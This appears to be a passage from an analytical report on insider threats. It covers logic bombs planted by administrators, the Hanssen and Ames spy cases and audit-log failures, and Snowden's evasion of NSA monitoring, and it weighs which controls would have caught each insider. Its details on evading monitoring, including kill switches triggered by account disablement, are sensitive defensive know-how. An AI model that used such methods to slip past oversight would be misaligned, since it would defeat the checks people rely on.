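The employer also has to tell colleagues that the person has left, as the cancer research case shows, and collect laptops and other equipment. A demotion calls for a similar review, because some cases in the 2008 study also involved privilege creep.

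Disabling departing employees' own access would have prevented at most 26% of cases, those in which the employer had never disabled it. A complete procedure might also have stopped many of the 31% of insiders who got in after their employer had disabled their access, bringing the maximum to 57%. Two employers had deliberately let a former employee keep limited access, and both former employees used it to attack. Ending that access as well would raise the maximum to about 61%.

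Most of the remaining cases involved people who still worked for the victim. After one organisation demoted its lead software developer and cut his pay, he erased the only copy of a critical program's source code from his laptop. Recovering the code from him took several months. A backup that he did not control would have limited the damage. Another employee had an excellent reputation and no pending dismissal that would have prompted his employer to take precautions, but he sabotaged his own project to hide that he was missing deadlines.

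Resignations are harder to handle than dismissals because the employee chooses the moment. One organisation's only system administrator quit without warning and refused to reveal the administrator passwords until the organisation met his financial demands. A checklist would not have helped much, because nobody else had the system privileges to carry it out. The organisation needed a second administrator, or at least a copy of the passwords that he did not control.

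A termination procedure also cannot take back what an insider has learned or copied. One insider had reported a security flaw to his managers, who did not fix it, and he exploited it after they dismissed him. In the Akhter case, prosecutors allege that Muneeb copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and was still using them to get into strangers' airline, hotel and bank accounts in December 2025, almost ten months after his dismissal. Closing every account does not remove code that an insider planted while employed, and that code can do damage without anyone logging in.

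## Logic bombs and other delayed sabotage

A logic bomb is code planted in a system to do damage later, at a set time or when a condition is met. Suppose a firm's administrator adds a few lines to a program that tidies the accounts every night. When he saves the change, the system checks that he has permission, and he does. After that, the program runs under the server's authority, so his permissions no longer matter. The firm can dismiss him a month later, disable all his accounts and change every shared password, but the extra lines will still run until somebody finds and removes them.

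Delay also makes recovery harder. The firm's nightly backups will have copied the altered program, so restoring a recent backup may restore the bomb. The firm needs a backup from before the change, and it may not know when the change was made.

### What sets a bomb off

The simplest trigger is a date. It suits an insider who wants to leave before the code runs, but the code has to stay unnoticed until then, and it will run even if the insider no longer has a grievance.

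Other bombs run when something happens on the system, such as a user logging on. An insider can combine such a trigger with a date. In a 1996 case at Omega Engineering, a manufacturer in New Jersey, prosecutors dated the damage to July 30. Computerworld's *Jury Convicts Net Manager in Landmark Case* (2000) reports that the first employee to log on the next morning unwittingly set the bomb off.

The insider's own removal can also trigger the code. It checks whether his account still works and does its damage if the check fails. An employer can therefore set off the sabotage by correctly disabling a departing employee's account.

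An employer can test for some triggers on an isolated copy of the system by setting its clock forward, or by disabling the departing employee's account there before doing so on the live system. The employer cannot test every event that might set off a bomb.

### Three bombs that ran

Omega made measuring instruments for NASA, the US Navy and private companies. Timothy Lloyd administered its file system until the company demoted him in August 1995. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he stayed late on three evenings between February and May 1996 to test a logic bomb on the file server. The tests worked, and he restored the data without the company noticing. Omega fired him on July 10. Twenty days later the bomb deleted Omega's most critical manufacturing programs, and the company put its losses at more than $10 million.

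Omega had no other copy. Computerworld reports that Lloyd had recently moved the programs from individual workstations to the central server, and that he took the backup tapes home and reformatted them. The 2005 sabotage study by the U.S. Secret Service and CERT/SEI opens with an unnamed case that closely matches this one. It also reports that the administrator in that case intimidated a co-worker into handing over the only backup tapes, and that the losses led to about 80 layoffs.

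A jury convicted Lloyd in May 2000. An appeals court later restored the verdict, according to Computerworld's *Court reinstates guilty verdict on computer saboteur*. Lloyd was sentenced to 41 months in prison and, according to Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison*, ordered to pay over $2 million.

Roger Duronio, a system administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, had access to its whole network, including from home, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2002). Prosecutors said he built the logic bomb between about November 2001 and February 2002 and planted it on about 1,000 computers in branch offices.

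The UBS computer systems manager acted because he received a bonus of $32,500 when he had expected $50,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2006) recounts that he resigned on February 22, 2002 and went straight to his broker's office to bet that the parent company's shares would fall. He made his last trade on March 1, and the bomb began deleting files at 9:30 a.m. on March 4. Assessing and repairing the damage cost more than $3 million. The share price held steady, and he lost everything he had staked.

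Investigators found that someone had used Duronio's account to write and install the bomb, and traced its creation to his home computer. He blamed a co-worker. The account name alone could not have proved who planted the bomb, but his bets against UBS probably made his story harder to believe. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his conviction and sentence in *USA v. Duronio* (2009).

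Davis Lu was a software developer at a company in Ohio, which The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies as Eaton, a power management business. A reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, by August 4, 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and blocked logins. He also wrote a "kill switch" to lock out every user if the company disabled his account. It activated on September 9, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users around the world. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

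The August crash had already given the company a warning. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company* describes how the company investigated the crash and found unauthorised code on a server, then more code that deleted user profiles. The company had evidently not disarmed the kill switch by September 9, whenever it made those discoveries. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in August 2025. There appears to have been no appeal ruling by early December 2026.

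### Two bombs that colleagues found

Yung-Hsun Lin, a system administrator at the prescription company Medco Health Solutions, feared layoffs when Medco separated from its parent company, Merck, in 2003. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Systems Administrator Gets 30 Months in Prison for Planting “Logic Bomb”* (2008), he admitted writing code that October to wipe Medco's servers on his next birthday, April 23, 2004. The code targeted more than 70 servers, which held, among other things, a database that pharmacists checked for dangerous interactions between a patient's drugs.

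Lin kept his job but left the bomb in place. It failed to go off on his birthday because the code contained an error. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Systems Administrator Arrested on Indictment Charging Him with Setting Computer “Logic Bomb”* (2006) reports the allegation that he corrected the error in September 2004 and set the bomb to go off on his next birthday. On January 1, 2005, another administrator investigating a system error found the bomb, and Medco's security staff disabled it.

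Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contract engineer, worked on servers at the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The company dismissed him at about 1 p.m. on October 24, 2008, but left his access on until that evening. The real estate news service Inman (2009), citing the FBI's complaint, reports that somebody used his account and laptop to log in to a development server at 2:53 p.m. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010) confirms that he planted a script that day, set to destroy all the data on the network on January 31, 2009. A senior engineer found the script inside a routine program on October 29.

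Fannie Mae had between 4,000 and 5,000 servers. Its engineers believed the script would have caused millions of dollars in damage and disrupted or halted operations for at least a week. Makwana's is the only one of the five bombs that promptly revoking access at dismissal would have prevented, since he planted it after he was dismissed.

| Insider and victim | Job | From planting to trigger | How it came to light | Prison sentence |
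|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd, Omega | Network administrator | 160 days from the first known test | It ran | 41 months |
| Duronio, UBS PaineWebber | System administrator | At least 10 days | It ran | 97 months |
| Lu, Eaton | Software developer | Apparently at least 36 days | It ran, after earlier crashes had prompted an investigation | 48 months |
| Lin, Medco | System administrator | About 200 days to the first date and 570 to the second | A colleague found it after 15 months | 30 months |
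| Makwana, Fannie Mae | Contract engineer | 99 days | A colleague found it after 5 days | 41 months |

### A colleague, a coding error and luck

In both cases where the bomb did no damage, a colleague read the code and recognised what it was. Neither colleague seems to have been looking for sabotage. Network Computing's *Fannie Mae Contractor Indicted For Logic Bomb* reports that, according to an FBI affidavit, the Fannie Mae engineer found the script by accident. The Medco administrator was trying to find the cause of an error.

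Medco also escaped damage because of a mistake in Lin's code. His bomb had been on its servers undetected for more than six months when it failed to go off in April 2004. Nobody noticed the failure, which gave Lin time to repair the bomb. A colleague discovered it the following January, which would have been too late if Lin had written it correctly the first time.

Luck of this kind depends partly on how often people read the code on live systems. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that a colleague reads the altered file closely enough to notice the change. The chance of finding the bomb within *n* weeks is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 51% over the 14 weeks before Makwana's script was due to run, but only 7% over the ten days between Duronio's resignation and his attack. Doubling the weekly chance to 10% would raise the 14-week figure to 77%. The weekly chances are invented, but the example shows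 why a long delay is also a risk for the insider.

Finding a logic bomb before it runs can also preserve evidence. Makwana's script would have cleared the logs that recorded his visit to the development server. Because the engineer found the script before it ran, investigators could still match the login to Makwana's account and laptop.

The two discoveries in these five cases can't be used to estimate how often employers find logic bombs, because all five cases led to prosecutions, and a faulty bomb that nobody finds doesn't lead to one.

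### Testing four controls against the cases

Prosecutors describe the victims' security only in passing, so we have to infer what each control would have done from what the insider managed to do.

Change control forbids anyone to alter a live system without a recorded and approved request. Fannie Mae had at least a rule of this kind. Prince (2009), in *Fired Engineer at Fannie Mae Accused of Planting Malware Time Bomb*, reports that the company dismissed Makwana for running a script that changed server settings without his supervisor's approval. The script was not malicious. But the rule only let managers punish him afterwards, and he could still make another unapproved change on the afternoon they dismissed him. Software that blocked unapproved changes would have been a much better defence. It would have hindered all five insiders if they could not switch it off. Lloyd, Duronio and Lin were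 administrators, so somebody else would have had to control it.

Lu's case is the best argument for independent code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before it goes live. He named his kill switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of user accounts. A reviewer who asked what the name meant would have had reason to ask why the software depended on one employee's account. Review would have been less effective against an administrator who could put code directly on a server, unless the system also required a second person's approval.

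Integrity checks compare the files on a live system with a record of the approved versions and report any differences, so they can catch changes that bypassed review. Lin wrote his bomb in October 2003, and prosecutors alleged that he altered it that November and again in September 2004, so a daily check could have exposed it each time. At UBS, a check would have shown the same unexplained code on about 1,000 computers. At Fannie Mae, a check the next morning could have found the altered program four days before the engineer did. Integrity checks work only if the insider cannot edit the approved record and somebody investigates the differences. They would also miss malicious code that a reviewer had approved.

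Protected backups are copies that the people running the live system cannot alter or delete. They do not stop a bomb, but at Omega, one set of tapes out of Lloyd's reach could have saved the manufacturing programs. At Fannie Mae, the script would have reached the contingency and backup servers and destroyed the backup software, so a copy on the same network might not have survived. Backups would have helped less against Lu's kill switch, which locked users out rather than erasing the company's data. Even with backups, Medco's pharmacists would have had to manage without the drug database until the servers were restored.

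Gardner and colleagues include change controls and secure backups among their 22 recommended practices. The five cases suggest that an employer should not let the same administrator control both. Most of the damage in Lloyd's case resulted from his being able to change the live system and also get hold of the backups.

### Changes that cause no visible failure

All five insiders wrote code to cause damage their employers could hardly miss, and three of the bombs were discovered because systems failed. But Lloyd deleted and restored data in his tests without anyone noticing, and Lin's code stayed on Medco's servers for 15 months.

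A change that left everything running would be even harder to find. If Lin had altered a few entries in the drug database instead of trying to wipe it, pharmacists would still have received answers, some of them wrong, and there would have been no outage to investigate. The altered entries would gradually have spread to the backups, and even after discovering the problem, Medco would have had to work out which prescriptions to recheck.

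Change control, review and integrity checks could still help, because they look for unauthorised changes rather than failures. However, a drug database often changes for legitimate reasons, so reviewers would have to find a bad entry among many legitimate ones. Medco could also have tested the results, for example by having someone outside the administrators' team check that the database still flagged a list of known dangerous combinations. That would catch changes to the drugs on the list but not to others. It could also miss a change that took effect only under conditions the test did not reproduce, a problem that also arises when testing AI models for hidden behaviour.

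## Hanssen, Ames and the records nobody reviewed

When a spy copies a file, the only trace on the computer may be a line in an audit log. Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Aldrich Ames of the CIA each sold secrets to Moscow for years, using access their employers had given them. The FBI had a log of Hanssen's computer searches but did not read it until it suspected him. The evidence against Ames was in bank records, meeting reports and colleagues' remarks, which the CIA took years to put together.

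### Hanssen's three periods as a spy

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), he spied in three periods. From 1979 to 1981 he worked for the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, and stopped after his wife found him reading one of its messages in their basement. From 1985 to 1991, his most active period, he worked for the KGB. He went back to spying for the KGB's Russian successor in 1999 and continued until his arrest on February 18, 2001, two months before he had to retire. He is known to have betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. In 2002 a court sentenced him to life in prison.

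After the arrest, the attorney general asked William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, to lead an outside review. The review's report, *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), estimated that Hanssen had handed over 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks. Much of this took no technical skill. He photocopied documents at work and walked out with them, and before one delivery he grabbed the first thing he could find.

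### The log of his searches

In 1995 the FBI introduced Automated Case Support (ACS), a central computer system for its investigative records. That February it posted Hanssen to the State Department as a liaison officer. The job took a few hours a day, and nobody supervised him or evaluated his performance for six years. He had a desktop computer connected to ACS.

He used it to find out whether the FBI suspected him. He searched for his own name in several spellings, his home address, the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, and the code names of espionage investigations. In the spring of 1999 he came across the FBI's search for a mole, a spy hidden inside an American agency. The mole was Hanssen, but the FBI suspected a CIA officer, whose name Hanssen learned within a day.

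Hanssen needed only an ordinary user's access to the FBI's Automated Case Support system (ACS). The FBI later concluded that about 500 of the documents he opened should have had tighter restrictions, but much of the rest was open to staff generally. Investigators had meant to keep the mole hunt out of ACS, but some uploaded documents about it by mistake.

After Hanssen's arrest, FBI staff used the ACS audit log to identify thousands of files that he had downloaded or displayed long enough to read. Nobody had looked earlier because the FBI reviewed these logs only after an allegation. Under that rule, the logs could help build a case against an existing suspect but could not be used to find a new one.

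When the FBI's New York office tried out ACS in 1995, an intern with ordinary access got into several restricted files in an afternoon. The office's agents generally refused to upload certain national security information, despite FBI policy. The Webster Commission found that Hanssen had endangered only two of New York's human sources, both through documents that other offices had uploaded. The Russian squads in the Washington office, which had uploaded some of their information, had many sources compromised. The two offices may have differed in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with the principle of least privilege. New York's refusal to upload also kept agents elsewhere from finding information that might have helped their own cases.

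### Would an audit have flagged him?

In its summary, the Webster Commission wrote that an auditing program "would surely have flagged" Hanssen's checks on whether he was under investigation. In its detailed chapter, the commission was more cautious, writing that any one of the searches "might have alerted an auditor" and that many should have. Whether auditing would have caught the searches depends on which rule the auditors used and who read the alerts. The table shows how some possible rules would have handled the searches the commission described.

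| Rule: alert when an employee... | Would Hanssen have set it off? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| searches for their own name | Yes | An agent may be looking for a report he wrote. |
| searches for their own home address | Yes | There are few innocent reasons, but the system needs access to personnel records. |
| searches for espionage cases outside their job | Yes | The system needs an up-to-date record of what each job requires. |
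| searches for a spy's drop site | Only if the FBI knew of the site | The FBI did not know which sites he was using. |
| searches for prominent people | Yes, on more than 20 occasions for the Clinton family | Most of those caught would probably be nosy rather than disloyal. |

The home address rule looks the best of these. In August 2001 the FBI had 174 people in its security programs, or 0.64% of its staff, which implies a workforce of about 27,000. To use invented rates, suppose that one employee in 50 searched for their own name in a year, and one in 1,000 for their home address. The name rule would flag about 540 people, while the home address rule would flag about 27, few enough for a small team to investigate properly.

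The FBI had no such team. The Webster Commission found that some systems had too few staff to carry out the required audits, and that staff reviewed the resulting logs sporadically, if at all. ACS did have one kind of alert, called a "silent hit", which went to the agent in charge when someone without permission searched for certain highly restricted cases. But each agent would have learned only that one colleague had looked for one case. Somebody had to see the alerts from all the espionage cases to notice that the same liaison officer kept searching for them. The alerts also didn't cover cases that staff had forgotten to restrict.

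So "surely" is too strong for auditing in general, though it is fair for a program that checked for searches of this kind and sent the results to an independent reader. Even that program would have come late, because ACS did not exist until 1995, ten years after Hanssen gave the KGB the names of the FBI's most important Soviet sources.

Hanssen told the commission that he probably would not have made those queries if the FBI had been monitoring computer use. In that case the audit would have flagged nothing, but it would have kept him from using ACS to watch the investigators, and perhaps from collecting much of what he sold after 1999. It would not have stopped him from photocopying the documents he received in his job.

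### Violations that nobody put on file

An auditor who questioned Hanssen would also have had to disbelieve his explanation, and his colleagues had a poor record of doubting him. In the late 1980s he disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was debriefing. Colleagues told a supervisor and informally tried to keep secrets from him, but nobody documented the breach. In 1992 he broke into a senior colleague's computer and took a classified document. He grew nervous and reported the break-in himself, claiming he had done it to show that security was weak, and nobody questioned his story.

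Later, when Hanssen was at the State Department, FBI computer specialists found a password-breaking program on his computer. They wrote up the incident and referred it to the FBI's security manager. Hanssen said he had needed an administrator's password to connect a color printer. The manager took no action, and nobody recorded the incident in Hanssen's personnel or security file.

Each excuse was just about plausible on its own. A manager who had the earlier break-in on file might have been less ready to believe the printer excuse. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General accepted that the violations did not necessarily point to espionage, but argued that they made Hanssen unfit to handle sensitive information. Fitness is a more useful standard for an employer, who can restrict a careless employee's access without first proving that he is a spy.

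Two people warned the FBI about Hanssen. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor in Chicago that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. The two men remember the conversation differently, but the inspector general's investigators believed the supervisor had heard enough to justify following up. The supervisor dismissed the warning, partly because no procedure required him to pass it on. In 1997 Earl Pitts, a former FBI agent who had pleaded guilty to spying, told debriefers he had heard that Hanssen had hacked into an FBI computer. The FBI did not pursue this because it already knew about the incident.

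The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen's background once in 25 years, in 1996. One supervisor told the investigator that Hanssen was in the "doghouse" with an assistant director over a matter involving a foreign intelligence service, and the investigator did not ask what that meant. Two references said his children had scholarships, a third said his wife's family was wealthy, and a fourth said he had money troubles. Nobody checked which of these was true. The investigators worked without his personnel file, security file or credit reports, and spoke mainly to references he had supplied.

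### Years on the wrong suspect

In late 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviet authorities had arrested its two most important sources, the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. Hanssen and Ames had both betrayed them. A task force tried to list everyone in the FBI who had known about the sources, but document controls were too poor to make this possible. It investigated none of the people who had known, and in September 1987 it reported that it had found no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

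After Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI searched for another mole who was reportedly even more damaging. A CIA officer soon became its main suspect. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General considered him an understandable first choice, but found that investigators kept pursuing him after an extensive inquiry produced no conclusive evidence. They sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that described him as a major KGB mole and asked whether it could prosecute him. The report left out the serious doubts of several senior FBI managers. During the search, the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting that the mole might work for the FBI.

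In late 2000, the FBI received information identifying Hanssen. The inspector general's public summary does not name the source. The full report is classified because it details sensitive sources in the case, and it recommends recruiting more officers of hostile intelligence services who might know of moles. Both facts suggest the source was Russian. The FBI lured Hanssen back to headquarters by offering him a senior job, watched him, and arrested him after he left a package for the Russians. It later exonerated the CIA officer.

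### What Ames could reach

Ames was in charge of counterintelligence for the CIA's Soviet operations when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985 and asked for $50,000. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), recounts that two months later he gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten top-level sources, after carrying five to seven pounds of messages out of headquarters in plastic bags. Ten of the agents the CIA lost were executed. In the late 1970s the CIA had introduced random checks of people leaving its buildings, but it soon dropped them as inconvenient.

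Computers mattered much less to Ames than to Hanssen. According to the CIA Inspector General, Ames claimed that the systems he used for most of his time as a spy were little more than electric typewriters. That changed after he moved to the CIA's Counternarcotics Center in December 1991. The network there carried operational messages, and its terminals could copy files to floppy disks, a function the CIA had disabled on similar networks elsewhere. He was surprised that he could also see information about double agents that he did not need for his job.

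The two inquiries differ on how much harm Ames's access did. The CIA Inspector General wrote that it enabled him to compromise a significant amount of sensitive data. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that he could not pass on what he collected after the system changed in the fall of 1993, because he had no further meetings with the Russians. By then the FBI was investigating him, and the CIA had left his access in place to avoid alerting him.

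It is unclear whether the CIA had a log like the FBI's to review. The inspector general's findings on Ames's computer use do not mention one. The Senate committee recommended improving CIA security managers' ability to audit computer use, which suggests that they already had some ability but does not show that they could have reviewed what Ames opened. The more obvious missing controls were disabled disk drives and limits on his access.

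The CIA and FBI neglected another record, Ames's reports on his meetings with Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat. They had authorized the meetings so that Ames could assess Chuvakhin as a possible source, but Ames used the lunches to deliver documents and collect cash. By July 1985 he had stopped filing the required reports. The FBI knew that the meetings were continuing and asked the CIA for the reports two or three times, but neither agency insisted. Ames later said that full reports might have led officials to spot contradictions or end the meetings as unproductive. The missing reports were therefore a warning that officials could notice without a computer.

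### Cash for a house

Ames earned less than $70,000 a year, but in August 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Virginia. He also drove a Jaguar. From April 1985 to November 1993 he spent at least $1,397,300, about four times his take-home pay of $336,164. He told colleagues that his wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family.

In November 1989, a colleague who knew that Ames's wife did not come from a wealthy family reported him. A CIA investigator found no record of a mortgage on Ames's house, and in January 1990 the Treasury Department supplied details of three large cash transactions. The inquiry then stalled because the investigator left for a two-month training course, nobody took over his work, and his superiors gave him other leads when he returned. The CIA Inspector General concluded that assigning too few people to the financial inquiry had delayed Ames's identification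 by at least two years.

It was plausible that Ames's money came from his wife. In 1988 the same investigator had examined another employee who was spending far more than his salary. After a year's work, the investigator found that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. In 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá, relying on very limited information, reported that Rosario's family was prominent and financially stable. Ames's unexplained wealth was a good reason to investigate him, but it did not establish where the money came from.

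In 1991 the CIA and FBI formed a joint team, which listed 198 CIA employees with access to the betrayed cases and picked out 29 for priority attention. Ames was on the shorter list and was the only one whose finances the team examined. The team obtained his bank and credit card records in 1992, and in August it found that the dates of many of his deposits matched his meetings with Chuvakhin, a pattern that family money would not explain.

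The FBI opened an intensive investigation of Ames in 1993, and that September it found a note in his trash about a clandestine meeting. It arrested him on February 21, 1994. Neither inquiry credits a foreign informant with exposing him. A program begun in 1987 tried to recruit Soviet officers who might explain the losses, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that it produced only marginal results.

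After Ames's arrest, the CIA began requiring staff to file annual financial disclosure forms. The FBI never asked Hanssen for a detailed one. He told investigators that meaningful disclosure would have deterred him more than any other security measure, and he had felt safe putting KGB cash into a savings account in his own name a block from FBI headquarters. His account is weak evidence, because he gave it after his arrest and had lied for two decades. A form alone might not have caught Ames, who had a notarized letter ready that described his house as a gift from his mother-in-law. The Webster Commission recommended comparing employees' answers with outside financial records, which is closer to what worked in Ames's case.

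### Two passed polygraphs

A polygraph examiner compares a person's physical responses to important questions and to control questions. The CIA gave Ames a polygraph test in May 1986, a year after he began spying. He reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He said that his work involved such approaches and that he was worried about being approached in Rome, his next post. The examiner repeated the questions and passed him. When the FBI examined the charts in 1993, it also saw signs of deception in his answers about disclosing secrets.

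In a polygraph test in April 1991, Ames showed no reaction when asked whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service, but he did when asked about hidden contacts with foreigners. A different examiner retested him four days later and passed him. Neither examiner had seen the new background investigation, in which one co-worker said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. The first examiner noted that he was not fully convinced "because of the money situation". The pass made the investigators less suspicious, and that fall they put the inquiry on hold.

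The CIA Inspector General blamed the failure mainly on officials who did not share what they knew, and was reluctant to condemn the polygraph. After Ames's arrest, the CIA tightened its polygraph testing and ended up with several hundred employees whose results it could not resolve. Some waited years for assignments and promotions, and colleagues called them "ghosts". The Webster Commission reports that the authorities eventually closed all but a few of these cases as unrelated to counterintelligence.

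The case for the polygraph rests more on deterrence and on what people admit during a test than on detecting lies. Ames said he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a test the next year. In 1983 the CIA dismissed another officer, Edward Lee Howard, after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph. He took revenge by betraying operations to the KGB.

Hanssen never took a polygraph. After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random tests, but the FBI's leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General wrote that Hanssen never had to consider what would happen "when he failed". But Ames had passed twice, so Hanssen would not necessarily have failed.

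### What the FBI changed

The FBI created a Security Division in December 2001. By mid-2003 it had made polygraphs part of the reinvestigations it ran every five years, added random tests and set up a program to handle security incidents. It said financial disclosure would start in a month.

The FBI did less about ACS. A new audit program relied on case agents to check afterward who had opened their files. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General wanted immediate alerts and a check for employees trying to find out whether they were under investigation. It also criticized the lack of third-party auditing. The FBI replied in July 2003 that technical changes to ACS would not be "a smart business decision", because it expected the first part of a replacement that December.

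Meanwhile, the FBI had widened access to ACS. Agents investigating the attacks of September 11, 2001, complained that restrictions were keeping them from relevant files. On October 10, less than eight months after Hanssen's arrest, the FBI announced that it would lift many of the restrictions that evening. It stopped automatically restricting three categories of case to named people and 16 categories to the office that had opened the case. Staff had less than a day to seek an exemption from an assistant director.

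The Webster Commission accepted that the decision to lift the access restrictions might be defensible, but found that senior managers had made it essentially without consulting the FBI's security staff. The change exposed information from secret surveillance warrants, which agents may use in criminal cases only under tight rules. Restoring the restrictions later could not undo whatever staff had already read. With fewer limits on access, the FBI depended more on its audit logs to detect misuse, but in March 2002 the commission found that the FBI still generally did not review them.

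## Snowden and the power of system administrators

A system administrator's misuse of access is harder to detect than Robert Hanssen's searches, which were plainly odd for a liaison officer. An administrator's normal work includes moving large amounts of data, opening other people's folders, changing permissions and sometimes managing the logs. If an analyst copies 10,000 files in an afternoon, something is probably wrong, but an administrator who does the same may be following a manager's request.

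Edward Snowden was a contract system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. The fullest official account of what he did is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which the government declassified with heavy redactions. To avoid interfering with a possible prosecution, the committee's staff did not interview Snowden, his colleagues or his supervisors. They spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues and supervisors. Much of the account is therefore second-hand, and no trial had tested it when the committee wrote.

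### What his job let him reach

Snowden arrived in Hawaii at the end of March 2012 as a Dell employee. Part of his work was moving large numbers of files between servers. According to NPR's *Officials* (2013), the documents he leaked came from a file-sharing area on the NSA's internal website, and he was responsible for moving especially sensitive ones somewhere more secure. SBS's *Comment* explains that staff would then tag the documents, partly to help the agency detect improper copying, which means Snowden was helping to build a control against his own copying.

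According to Lonny Anderson, the NSA's director of technology, most of what Snowden took was open to anyone with the same top-secret clearance, which thousands of NSA staff had. Snowden's administrator privileges let him see slightly more, but they mattered mainly because they let him remove data from the network, which an ordinary user could not do.

The House Intelligence Committee dates Snowden's first mass downloads to July 12, 2012. He used tools that the NSA kept on its networks for administrators, and later searched colleagues' personal network drives, including those of people deciding on a job he had applied for. The Department of Defense Inspector General places the removal of documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Both accounts can be right if he gathered files inside the network before he began taking them out.

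In late March 2013 Snowden became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, and gained access to more documents. His new job gave him no reason to visit his old office, a 20-minute drive away, but he went back after hours to remove documents. Ending his access to the old office and its equipment when he changed jobs would probably have prevented this.

### The colleague who typed his password

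To reach some material, NSA staff needed a password and a digital certificate, which identifies the user. In *Congressional Notification*, Bauman (2014) told Congress that a civilian NSA employee had admitted letting Snowden use his certificate to reach information that he knew the agency had denied to Snowden. The employee also typed his password at Snowden's computer, unaware that Snowden was capturing it. He did not know that Snowden planned to disclose anything. He lost his clearance and resigned. A member of the military and another contractor also lost their access, but Bauman did not explain what they had done.

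In this instance the access control correctly denied Snowden access, but he got past it with the help of a colleague who trusted him. Any log entries made with the borrowed certificate would presumably have carried the colleague's name.

Snowden denied taking passwords a few weeks before Bauman wrote. ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014) reports that he was responding to a Reuters story, based on an unnamed source, that he might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to give him their logins. Reuters stood by the story, according to NDTV, and said it had not accused him of stealing. The House committee later wrote only that he had asked "several" co-workers. The evidence that contradicts Snowden's denial is strongest for the one employee who confessed to the FBI, while the figure of 20 to 25 is much less certain.

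### Why nobody stopped the copying

The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's copying did not set them off because his job involved large transfers. One official told NPR, "He was observed [moving documents], but it was his job." In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held far more data than most people's and asked him about it, and Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

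Anderson acknowledged that the NSA had no alert for an administrator removing documents from the network. The House committee also found a weakness in how the Hawaii site had set up its computers, and saw no evidence that the agency had known about it.

Vetting had failed earlier. Snowden's supervisors at the CIA, where he worked until 2009, had repeatedly counselled him about his behaviour. The NSA checked a shared clearance database before taking him on, but missed an entry made after the check. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information because of that entry. Investigators who completed a background reinvestigation in 2011 did not interview his CIA supervisors, and the next year he became an administrator at NSA Hawaii. The committee could not tell whether the NSA would have treated him differently if it had known about the entry.

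On May 15, 2013, Snowden asked for two weeks' unpaid leave, supposedly for medical treatment, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen began looking for him on June 3, after he failed to return. It reported him to the NSA's security office on June 5, the day *The Guardian* published its first story from the documents. He publicly identified himself on June 9. The NSA learned of the breach from the disclosures, almost 11 months after the mass downloads began.

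At the White House on June 17, officials asked Anderson whether there was another Snowden. He replied that he didn't know.

### The rules adopted after Manning

The government had already tightened its rules after an earlier leak. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army private, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of Pentagon and State Department documents. President Obama responded with an order. *Executive Order 13587* (2011) required every agency with a classified network to run a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats, and it covered contractors who used those networks. It also created a task force to write binding minimum standards within a year, including standards for user audits and monitoring. The order barred these programmes from trying to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing.

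The order made the NSA's director and the secretary of defense jointly responsible for technical standards to protect classified networks. The NSA, from which Snowden copied files, was therefore supposed to help set the standards for the rest of the government.

The White House issued the minimum standards in November 2012, according to *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, a notice from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees contractors' security. That was 13 months after the order and four months after Snowden's mass downloads began. The matching requirements for contractors were still pending, as the notice's title indicates.

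Officials quoted in Dawn's *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013), a Reuters report, said that the NSA had also not installed the latest version of its monitoring software in Hawaii before Booz Allen assigned Snowden there, mainly because the site lacked the bandwidth to run it properly. Intelligence agencies then missed Congress's October 1, 2013, deadline for having such software fully in use, as emptywheel's *The Spooks Will Never Have Their Software Self-Spying Working* recounts.

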